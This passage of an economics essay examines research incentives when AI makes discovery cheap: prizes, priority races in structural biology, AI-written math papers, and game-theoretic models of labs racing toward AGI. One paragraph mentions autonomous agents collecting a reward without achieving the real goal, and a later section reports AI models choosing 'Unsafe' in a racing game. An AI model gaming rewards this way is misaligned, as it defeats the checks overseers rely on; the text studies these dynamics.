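The expensive part of developing a drug comes after the idea. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of generating a hypothesis to approach zero while physical testing remains costly. They cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing a new drug to market, and note that the cost, adjusted for inflation, has roughly doubled every nine years. Trials also need volunteers, and AI can't easily increase their number.

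A prize for a promising molecule would pay for discovery, the part of drug development that has become cheap. To replace a patent, the prize would have to go to a drug that had passed its trials and be large enough to cover their cost. Kremer thought patent buyouts might suit pharmaceuticals particularly well. But regulatory approval doesn't show how much better a drug is than existing treatments, so it is a poor guide to how much to pay. A sponsor could instead pay according to how much the drug is used. Under the advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines, for example, donors promised to subsidise doses of any vaccine that met their standard.

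Spulber (2014), in *Prices versus Prizes*, objects that government prizes would lose the information that market prices provide to guide both invention and commercialisation. The objection is more convincing for drugs than for proofs. If AI produces thousands of plausible molecules, someone has to choose which few are worth testing. Companies that expect to earn money from sales have a reason to choose carefully, although they will also favour diseases whose patients can pay.

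A safety method for AI is the hardest of the three. Suppose a government offers a prize for a way to stop models from deceiving people. It can test entries on today's models, but the method may matter most for more capable models that nobody has built yet. If the government publishes the test, entrants can tune their methods to pass it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that autonomous agents are especially good at collecting a reward without achieving the real goal, and such agents would probably do much of the research. If the government keeps the test secret, entrants have to trust its judgement.

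An auction wouldn't help either. A safety method might earn its owner 10 while sparing everyone else 10,000 in expected harm. Bidders would offer about 10, and doubling the winning bid would raise the payment to only 20. Kremer's markup is based on the usual ratio of social to private value, which may be far too low for safety methods.

Research contracts fit this problem better because the government can pay for promising work without defining success in advance. But it has to choose whom to fund, and it pays even when the work fails. Prizes could still reward narrower tasks, such as finding a fault the sponsor has planted in a model.

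### When a prize starts a race

A prize of 2,000 for the first person to make the invention in the example would attract as many rivals as the patent. It would save buyers the 1,000 in lost use, but not the 1,950 in duplicate work. Kremer's buyout with a markup of two would pay about 4,000, which could support up to eighty rivals. He argued that buyouts could remove the incentive to imitate patented products wastefully, but rivals would still race for the original patent.

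A smaller prize would attract fewer entrants. To choose the right size, the sponsor would need to know what inventing costs, which is difficult when that cost falls quickly. A prize that looked modest when the sponsor announced it could be forty times the cost of inventing a year later.

Another option is to pay more than one finisher. In this version of the earlier two-firm race, at the lower research cost, the second firm continues after the first succeeds and collects part of the 100. The research bill below includes both firms' spending until both have finished.

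| First and second payment | Yearly discovery rate per firm before either finishes | Average wait for the first result | Research bill | Payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 6.68 | 27 days | 33.3 | 33.2 |
| 60 and 40 | 1.80 | 3.3 months | 11.5 | 42.0 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.66 | 9.1 months | 6.1 | 43.4 |

Paying the second finisher 40 cuts the research bill by about two-thirds, even though both firms now complete the work. The second payment lowers the contest sensitivity: a firm that comes second loses much less, so it has less reason to pay for extra speed. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the public loses by waiting three months instead of four weeks. That loss would be small for most proofs but could be enormous for a vaccine during an epidemic.

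The sponsor also has to limit the number of paid places. If a sponsor promises to divide 2,000 equally among everyone who succeeds, forty rivals can still afford to enter at a cost of 50 each. They have less reason to hurry but just as much reason to enter. A sponsor could avoid this by choosing a few teams in advance and paying each one that succeeds, which makes the prize more like a research contract.

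A prize is supposed to make the invention public, but once the winner publishes it, a second team can copy it and claim to have worked independently. The sponsor could keep all entries sealed until a deadline, but this would delay everyone else's use of the result. For a proof, the sponsor could require the second team to give a different argument, although a capable model that has read the first proof might be able to produce one easily.

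## Credit for being first and the quality of published research

Mathematicians publish most of their proofs without the offer of a prize because scientists already get credit for their discoveries. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957) that the only thing scientists own in their findings is other people's recognition that they made them. Under the priority rule, that recognition goes to whoever publishes first.

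Credit for being first can make it worthwhile to publish a finding that nobody would pay for, so it is an important exception to premise 4, that hiding a finding pays better than patenting or publishing it. But it also gives scientists a reason to hurry.

### Credit in exchange for disclosure

In *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained why the priority rule leads scientists to disclose what they find. Basic research rarely leads straight to a product, so a scientist who keeps a result private usually earns nothing from it. Publishing it builds a reputation, which later brings grants and promotion. Waiting is risky because someone else may publish the same result first.

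According to *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), Dasgupta and David also suggested that scientists might reward only the first team because, once a result is public, a second team can't prove that it would have succeeded without reading the first paper. The same doubt applies when an AI system repeats a rival's discovery. It therefore mattered that, by Alpöge's account, the Claude model that reproduced some of OpenAI's August results had no internet access.

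The same rule encourages secrecy until publication, because an unpublished result earns no credit and a hint could help a rival. In a survey by Hill and Stein, 80% of structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, said they rarely or never circulated findings before a journal published them. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) cites an earlier description by Dasgupta and David of researchers in this field deliberately delaying the release of their data. Since 1999, most journals have required structural biologists to deposit their data in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, but only when they publish.

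The field used to be more open. Scientists who managed to grow a crystal of a protein, often the hardest part of the work, would announce it. Others then left that protein to them, so they could take their time over its structure. This custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarce. Cheap research could strain similar customs in other fields, because it brings in newcomers and uses up well-known problems faster.

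Academic researchers tend to keep their work secret only until the paper comes out, but a company may hide a training method for as long as it is useful.

### What a scooped team loses

A team scoops another when it publishes the same finding first. How hard scientists race should depend on how much the scooped team loses. Hill and Stein measured this loss in the published version of *Scooped!* (2025). They looked for pairs of teams that each deposited the same structure before the other's became public. The archive usually hides a deposit for two to six months, so neither could have copied the other. Hill and Stein found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

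Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. But journals published 85% of the scooped projects, and the losing paper received 44% of the pair's combined citations. This split is more even than the 60–40 prize split that cut research spending by about two-thirds in the earlier two-firm race.

Scientists expect to lose much more from being scooped than they actually do. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists about a paper they had just submitted. On average, they estimated a 27% chance of being scooped before publication, when the true figure was about 3%. They also expected a scooped paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the winning paper, when the actual difference was 21%. Since people decide how fast to work based on what they fear, scientists may rush nearly as much as they would if being scooped were penalized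 much more heavily.

The fear is more reasonable for beginners. After losing a race, novice scientists received 34% fewer citations to their later work, compared with 16% fewer for experienced ones.

These figures come from races in which both teams had already finished, and the order of publication was hard to predict but not strictly random. Credit may also work differently in other fields. A second protein structure helps confirm the first, but a second proof may add little once mathematicians have checked the first, so scooped mathematicians could lose a larger share of the credit.

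### Why the most promising structures were the least accurate

*Race to the Bottom* models a scientist who decides how long to work on a promising project before publishing. More time improves the result but increases the risk that someone else publishes first.

Suppose that m months of work achieve a fraction m/(m + 6) of the best possible quality, so six months gets halfway there. Each month of delay costs 2% of the project's value. One rival is certainly working on the same project, and is equally likely to have started at any point from D months earlier to D months later. If the loser receives a fraction p less credit than the winner, both scientists choose the m that satisfies

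6 / (m(m + 6)) = 0.02 + p / (D(2 − p)).

The left side is the proportional gain in quality from another month of work, and the right side is the loss from that month, first through the delay and then through the higher risk of being beaten. The results below assume that the rival may have started up to a year earlier or later, so D = 12.

| | Months of work | Share of best possible quality |
|---|---|---|
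| No rival | 14.6 | 71% |
| Loser receives 21% less credit | 11.5 | 66% |
| Loser receives 59% less credit | 7.9 | 57% |
| Winner takes all | 5.2 | 46% |

The second row uses the actual penalty in structural biology, and the third uses the larger penalty that scientists expect. In this example, the expected penalty does more damage than the actual one.

Hill and Stein add that scientists can choose which projects to start. Important projects attract more scientists, so the model predicts that the most important work will also be the most rushed.

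The Protein Data Bank is a good place to test this because it includes a score for how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein measured each protein's potential by predicting its citations from features that scientists knew before they began, such as which organism it came from. Compared with proteins at the 10th percentile of potential, those at the 90th were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished their structures two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

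Adjusting for proteins' size and complexity, in case important ones are harder to work on, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. A stronger test compares other researchers with the structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission was to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they had less reason to worry about priority. They spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, and the quality of their structures fell less steeply as potential rose. From this comparison, Hill and Stein attribute a quality gap of about 0.4 standard deviations to competition.

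This is better evidence than the raw gap of 0.7, but the two kinds of team also differed in other ways. For example, the structural-genomics groups tended to work on smaller, simpler proteins.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They told some structural biologists that a rival was probably working on the same project and told others that nobody was. Those told of a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks. The true drop may be larger, since people may not like to admit to cutting corners. Scientists in other fields mostly responded in the same direction.

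Later work repaired most of the lost quality, but it was expensive. A team that wants a sharper structure usually has to grow a new crystal and repeat the experiment. Hill and Stein counted about 19,000 to 55,000 repeat structures, depending on the definition, and valued each at $80,000 to $160,000. This puts the cost of racing at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The upper figure includes repeats that brought no improvement, so the lower end is easier to defend. Neither figure includes losses from waiting an average of about three years for a better structure.

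Rushing to publish does less harm when others can build on unfinished work. For example, a mathematician who finds a gap in someone else's proof can often fill it and keep the rest.

### When starting a study costs almost nothing

When research takes less time and effort, its quality changes partly because studies become easier to start. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science but reforms can help*, simulated scientists who differed in the sample sizes they used. Larger samples give more reliable results but take longer to collect, which gives rivals more time to publish first. Each new generation in the simulation tended to copy the most successful scientists. When the first to publish received most of the credit, samples shrank over the generations, and they shrank further when competition was stronger.

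Increasing the time needed to start a study had the opposite effect. Suppose each participant takes a day to test. With no preparation time, a scientist can run five studies of 20 people in the time it takes to run one study of 100. If every study also needs 100 days of preparation, the large study takes 200 days and each small one takes 120, so running the large study means giving up fewer than two small ones. In *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, Tiokhin gives the example of requiring scientists to register the plan of every study in advance. The paperwork slows everyone down, but especially those who produce many careless studies.

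One reviewer of the simulation called its main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". The crucial assumption is that a publication earns the same credit whether its study is large or small. If readers could easily recognise weak studies and gave them less credit, scientists would gain less by hurrying. Some experimental evidence supports the effect of competition itself. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) found that people gathered less information when competing to be first.

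Automated research can reduce the work of starting a project to writing a prompt. It can also lead rivals to start at closer to the same time, because when a company releases a better model, thousands of people can try it on the same famous problems that week.

In the two-scientist example with the 21% penalty, suppose rivals now start within three months of each other instead of within a year. Each works for 7.5 months instead of 11.5, and quality falls from 66% to 56%. But if AI also makes improving and checking a result ten times faster, the scientists publish after 2.9 months and quality reaches 83%. The drop in quality therefore depends on AI making projects easier to start without speeding up improvement and checking as much. This is plausible for biology that depends on slow experiments, but much less plausible for mathematics.

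### Checking 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows what happens when starting on a problem takes very little effort. Most of the roughly 4,000 problems got only one prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI reported solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%, in 722 manuscripts. It warned readers that results without a computer-checkable proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

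The three withdrawals, which Retraction Watch traced to a sign error, were 0.4% of the total. This low rate includes only errors found within a day, and nobody could have read the whole collection in that time.

About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Roughly 400 papers did not. If a human referee needed 20 hours for each, checking them all would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Some of the work of research has moved from the author, who used to spend months on a proof, to the readers.

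For the papers with code, the trade-off between speed and correctness largely disappears. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so an author can't save time by leaving a gap. Readers still have to confirm that the code states the right problem, but that is usually much less work than following the proof.

Competition can still affect when authors publish the Lean code. If translating a proof into Lean takes an extra week, an author who fears being scooped will post the ordinary version first. Mathematicians could remove this incentive by basing priority on the date of the checked proof. They would also need other ways to reward clear explanations and proper credit for earlier work, since Lean doesn't check for either.

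Some results are easy to check even without special software. In July 2026, Alpöge announced on social media that he had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (Hammersley, 2026, *Frontier models, transparency and trust*). The conjecture is that if a polynomial formula for moving points in space passes a certain test, another polynomial formula can always reverse it. Alpöge's formula passes the test but sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). No formula can reverse that, because it would have to send one point back to two.

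Anyone can confirm this with a page of algebra. Alpöge included links to an online calculator, and within a day mathematicians had validated the result and Terence Tao and others were writing about it. The hurried announcement did no harm in this case because readers could check the result quickly.

### Competing for credit without the best model

Alpöge works for the company that made the model he used. Hammersley argues that access to unreleased models gives researchers at AI companies a significant advantage, and that mathematical research is shifting towards those companies. A company can run its model on thousands of open problems before anyone outside can use it. By the time the public gets a comparable model, the company may already have published the easiest results.

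The advantage on any one problem may be brief, since public models can sometimes repeat a result soon afterwards. But under the priority rule, an outsider who is a day late can still lose much of the credit.

Outsiders may also receive less credit when they publish first. Hill and Stein found that a highly regarded lab received 65% of the two papers' combined citations when it scooped a relatively unknown lab, while an unknown lab that scooped a highly regarded one received 46%. If mathematicians give credit the same way, an unknown mathematician who beats OpenAI to a proof may gain less from it than OpenAI would have.

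Mathematicians without access to the best models could avoid famous problems and look for new questions, which a company can't find on a list of open problems. They could also explain and extend what the models find. Both kinds of work are valuable, but the priority rule tends to reward them less than solving a well-known problem.

Companies value scientific credit mostly because it helps them attract customers, investors and employees. OpenAI benefits when these groups see that its model can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This makes publication attractive even if mathematicians decide that a proof found with a single prompt deserves little credit.

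### Why labs publish theorems but not training methods

To get credit for a theorem, a lab normally has to publish the proof, since few mathematicians would accept the result without one. But a lab that finds a better training method can get credit by releasing the improved model, or just its test scores, without explaining the method. The lab also has more to lose by disclosing a training method, because rivals can use it, while a theorem in geometry rarely helps them.

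Mathematicians once treated their own methods this way. In 1535, Niccolò Tartaglia won a public contest by solving thirty cubic equations his opponent had set. He kept his method secret because it could help him win other contests. His answers were easy to check by substituting them into the equations, so he didn't need to reveal how he found them. Gerolamo Cardano persuaded him to share the method in 1539 and published it in 1545. OpenAI's October release was more open than Tartaglia's contest because it included the proofs.

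The priority rule therefore leads to openness only when a scientist has to disclose a finding to get credit for it. Mathematical proofs and most academic results meet this condition. Training methods usually don't, so cheaper research is unlikely to make labs publish more of them for credit. Labs may withhold security findings for a separate reason, which is that publishing them would be dangerous.

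### Publishing to block a patent

A company can also publish an invention just to stop others from patenting it, without wanting credit for it. This is called defensive publication. IBM did this in its *Technical Disclosure Bulletin*, which ran from 1958 to 1998 and described inventions that the company didn't want to patent.

Defensive publication makes the most sense for a company that can't get a valid patent but fears that a rival will. This could happen with an AI-generated invention if no person at the company conceived it but a scientist at the rival did.

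Kim and Poggi use a race between two firms to show when publishing a discovery is better than hiding it. Suppose firm A has found a new technology but can't patent it. A can publish it, which lets both firms use it, or hide it and risk B patenting it later and charging A for a licence.

| Speed of B's research | A hides | A publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Original rate | 568 | 495 |
| Twice as fast | 474 | 495 |
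| Ten times as fast | 363 | 495 |

Publishing becomes the better choice for A once B's research is about 1.7 times as fast as before. A benefits from giving the technology away only because B might otherwise patent it. Where that threat exists, faster research can make a profit-seeking company more open.

The threat is weaker for training methods, because patents on them are hard to enforce. Defensive publication is more useful for drugs, devices and other products that a patent holder can buy and examine.

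## Safety when speed is rewarded and the danger is shared

Premise 5 is that taking care over safety slows a lab down, while all labs share the danger of a catastrophe that would end the rewards for every competitor. Such a catastrophe would be worse than losing a patent race, in which a company loses money and time. If the premise is true, labs in a race will take less care than they would if they decided together. In most models of this trade-off, racing can add danger, but how much it adds depends heavily on the models' assumptions.

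### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on precautions. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. The winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

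Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The table gives the chance of disaster.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Four teams, enmity 0.5 | 75% | 84% | 80% |
| Four teams, enmity 1 | 88% | 90% | 90% |

More teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information all increase the danger. When nobody knows who is ahead, a team that cuts safety gains only a somewhat better chance of winning. When two bitter enemies both know that one of them leads by 0.1, the follower will cut its safety to overtake unless the leader's safety level is 0.1 or lower. The leader therefore has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead.

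These results concern knowledge of capabilities, so they do not support secrecy in general. The EA Forum's *AI race* article warns that if teams believed ignorance was safer, they might become more secretive and find it harder to trust each other.

Larger differences in skill make the race safer, because a strong team can take precautions and still win. If capabilities ranged up to 2 instead of 0.5, two bitter enemies who knew nothing about either team's capability would take every precaution, and two who knew both capabilities would face a 42% risk instead of 83%. Automated research could therefore make the race more dangerous by giving every lab AI researchers of similar quality. The labs would differ less in skill, so cutting corners would do more to decide who wins, although differences in computing power would remain.

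*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses a similar model, gives two reasons enmity might be low. Being first may not bring a very large advantage, and a disaster could damage the wider economy, which the other firms care about. The evidence that AI developers a few months behind still find customers supports the first reason.

### More firms and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. It finds that splitting the same industry among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and raises the chance of disaster when it arrives.

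They also find that above a critical number of firms, each firm keeps racing even though it expects AGI to leave it worse off. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, and a disaster costs every firm 100. With two equally matched firms and a 30% chance of disaster, each expects 35 − 30 = 5. With four such firms and a 35% chance, each expects about 16 − 35 = −19. A firm that quit would still face the danger from the other three. If that danger were 33%, quitting would be worth −33, so the firm keeps racing.

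According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while building it as fast as they can. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every company relieves each of the pressure to keep up.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. Below the critical number of firms, it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend part of the extra on safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. If automation makes research cheaper, that is like giving firms more resources, because the same budget buys more work. So in this model, cheaper research could reduce the danger when there are few competitors, as long as AI speeds up safety research about as much as capability research.

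Market structure therefore matters a lot. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers or a cautious public AI project could help in some circumstances, but their model doesn't show how many firms would be too many in the real industry.

### What a month of delay is worth

In Gan's model of this trade-off, each of three labs divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. When the labs race, they put 50% into capability research and 5% into safety research. The model covers the same period as the earlier example of a leader and a follower, ending when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

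The danger has two sources. Keeping a powerful model in use adds some risk every month, and training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet adds risk with every gain in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks. At the baseline rate, a year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

Slowing down therefore lets the labs reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also exposes them to danger for more months at each level.

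Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period. If the total is H, the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H),

so a 75% probability corresponds to a total of about 1.39. He calls the amount that one more month of delay takes off this total the value of a month, or V. When all three labs race, the extra safety knowledge from another month is worth about 10.8% and the extra exposure costs about 2.6%. Before rounding, the difference is 8.3%, which means that the delay lowers H by 0.083. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

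### Why a racing lab won't wait

Each lab chooses its research share to maximise

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B).

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe happens. H is the average of the hazards on the three labs' paths, because Gan assumes that each lab creates a third of the danger. In the second factor, T is the month when the lab finishes and r is the monthly discount rate, which makes later rewards worth less. The lab then receives B for surviving and has a probability p of winning the commercial prize Π.

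Suppose one lab considers finishing a month later than planned, while its rivals carry on as before. It makes the following comparison, where N is the number of labs, κ is the contest sensitivity, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to receive.

- Its rewards come a month later, which costs it r, or 0.25%.
- Its chance of winning falls, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. With κ = 0.075, N = 3 and π = 0.5, this is 2.5%.
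- The danger from its own research falls, but that is only one Nth of the total, so the gain is V/N.

The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. With three labs it is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

If a common rule delays all three labs together, no lab's chance of winning changes and the labs get the full reduction in danger. They benefit from the delay whenever V ≥ r, so their hurdle is only 0.25%.

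| Part of the racing hurdle | Per month |
|---|---|
| Impatience, which also applies under a common rule | 0.25% |
| Hazard externality | 0.50% |
| Competition for the prize | 7.50% |
| Total | 8.25% |

When V is 8.25%, a lab that waits alone gains 2.75% and loses the same amount, so it has no reason to slow down. If all three labs waited together, each would gain 8.25% and lose 0.25%.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

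The two hurdles differ enough to produce very different speeds. In the second row of the table, the hazard externality remains, but the prize is awarded by lottery, regardless of arrival date.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
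| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A research share of 0.06% still leaves substantial computing power for research, because Gan assumes that each lab's total doubles every six months. After 69 months the total has grown almost 2,900-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than the lab's entire stock at the start. Gan also assumes that half of baseline safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, so development becomes safer over time even when labs devote little to safety.

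The common rule maximises the labs' own combined payoff. It leaves out what the public would lose by waiting for better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the industry. The best speed for society could therefore be faster or slower than the rule's. The row with a 12-month limit shows a less extreme policy, which achieves about 28 of the 69 percentage points of risk reduction.

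With more labs, each one takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from. The hurdle therefore rises from 5.0% a month with two labs to 10.6% with four. These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't create more danger at a given speed. If each extra lab adds danger of its own, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

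### More safety work, faster racing

A regulator could require each lab to do more safety research without limiting its speed. In Gan's model this helps, but the labs respond by speeding up, because safer development makes another month of delay less valuable while the prize for arriving early stays the same.

The third column below applies Gan's equations to labs that do the extra safety work but keep capability research at 50%.

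| Computing power for safety | Capability research when labs race | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Risk when labs race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 65% | 68% |
| 25% | 75% | 46% | 54% |

Speeding up cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement, but mandatory safety work still lowers the risk considerably. The last row also shows a weakness of the model. A lab that spends 25% on safety and 75% on capabilities has nothing left for customers, which a real company could hardly afford. Labs in the model do this because sales during the race don't count towards their payoff.

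Automating research could increase or reduce the danger in this model, depending on what AI speeds up. If AI made safety research twice as productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 32% at unchanged speed, but only to 44% after the labs responded by racing faster.

If AI instead speeds up capability research alone, the period shortens and labs race harder. When the period would take nine months at the baseline research share, the value of a month at that share falls from 8.3% to about 4.6%, because each month of delay adds more exposure. With contest sensitivity unchanged, the labs put 95% of their computing power into research, finish in seven months and face a 77% risk. When the period would take 36 months, they put in 33% and face a 66% risk.

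Capability research may well benefit more from automation than safety research. The AI systems in *TasteVal* did best on tasks with fast and reliable scoring, and it is hard to score whether a safety method will work on models that don't exist yet.

### What the numbers rest on

The 75% probability and the 18-month period come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50% research share is Gan's own assumption, and he fitted the contest sensitivity to it, so the model isn't evidence that competition pushes real labs that far. But it can be used to work out how those same labs would behave under other rules.

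The true contest sensitivity could be much higher or lower than the fitted value. At half the fitted value, three racing labs use 8% of their computing power for research and the risk is 49%. At twice the fitted value, they use 95% and the risk is 81%.

These results also depend on the starting risk. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The value of a month at racing speed is then only 1.7%, which is still almost seven times the hurdle under the rule.

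Gan mentions surveys in which AI researchers gave median probabilities of 5% to 10% for a catastrophe. Those figures don't assume a full-speed race, so they aren't directly comparable to the risk from racing. But if that risk were 10%, a month of delay would be worth 0.63%, which is less than the 0.75% hurdle that labs would face with no contest. Impatience and the hazard externality alone would then push labs beyond a 50% research share. If the risk is below about 11.8%, competition for the prize can't explain that share in the model.

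The case for slowing down also depends on safety knowledge accumulating. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add months of exposure, so racing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. Someone who thinks useful safety research requires the next, more capable model could reasonably doubt how much delay at today's level would help.

Even within the baseline scenario, the share of the danger attributed to competition for the prize depends on which cause of the danger is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. If each lab instead first had to count all the danger from its own research, while still competing for the prize, the hurdle would fall to 0.25% + 2.5%, or 2.75%, and the risk to 33%. Removing the contest after that would lower the risk from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the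 total reduction.

The order of removal matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain from a better chance at the prize. The average over the two orders is 65%. In the scenario with a 25% risk, the contest's share is 69% if removed first and 20% if removed second, averaging 44%. The hazard externality therefore matters more than its 0.50% share of the hurdle suggests.

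Models also differ on who creates the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger comes only from the most advanced firm's technology, so a follower adds none until it takes the lead. When the danger is high enough compared with the profits from further development, each firm prefers to stop if its rival does too. The firms' problem is then mainly one of coordination. In Gan's model, by contrast, each lab would gain by speeding up again after everyone had slowed down.

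### People in a racing game

Experiments can test whether people sacrifice safety when they compete. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. Participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary technology company.

Each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more each round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

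Each Unsafe choice raised the risk of a setback, which could make a winner lose everything earned in the game. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only a player who chose Unsafe in every round faced the maximum, and one who chose it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

The data supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round onwards players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a separate test of people's willingness to gamble to predict their choices, but it didn't. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in the other groups.

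The rules may explain why a much higher maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe earns 9 points and half the prize, or 59 in total. Choosing Unsafe once is enough to win the whole prize and, even in the 90% group, adds only a 10% risk of losing everything. That raises the expected payoff to about 99, so people could choose Unsafe sometimes without being reckless.

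The findings about competition came from exploratory analysis that the researchers did after their predictions had failed. The clearest finding is that people copied each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This is an association, since both players were also reacting to everything that had happened earlier in the game.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that people take more risks when they fall behind. In one version of the analysis, being a step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, but only when both players had just played Safe. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the effect of being ahead went slightly in the opposite direction. The data are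 consistent with the claim but don't establish it.

The experiment also leaves out the central feature of premise 5, the hazard externality, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Sharing the danger might make people even less careful, since part of the harm would fall on someone else, or it might make them more considerate. Every player had a rival, so the study can't measure how much competition itself changed behaviour.

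### The same game with AI models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game against copies of themselves. The models' choices in the first five rounds varied widely.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
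| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

An opponent's last move best predicted the choices of both humans and Claude Sonnet 5, while GPT-5-nano responded more to how far ahead or behind it was. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was behind, as the human study suggested. When the prompt described the company's executive as tolerant of risk, the pattern reversed, and leaders chose Unsafe 63% of the time, compared with 50% for players in last place.

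A model can choose Safe without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the game correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. More capable models probably do better, but the researchers didn't give all of them the same test.

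If AI agents make more of the decisions in research, their tendencies could affect how carefully a lab works. These results depend too much on the prompt to predict that effect, but they suggest that two labs in the same competitive position might behave differently because they rely on different AI models. Theoretical models that assume identical firms leave out this possibility.

### Dangers that customers can price

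One reason to doubt premise 5 is that customers generally prefer products that don't harm them. A careless lab could reach the market first and still lose business to a more reliable rival.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that supplies an AI model to several competing companies. In one example, the companies are travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the lab and the agencies can pay for more safety training to make such accidents rarer.

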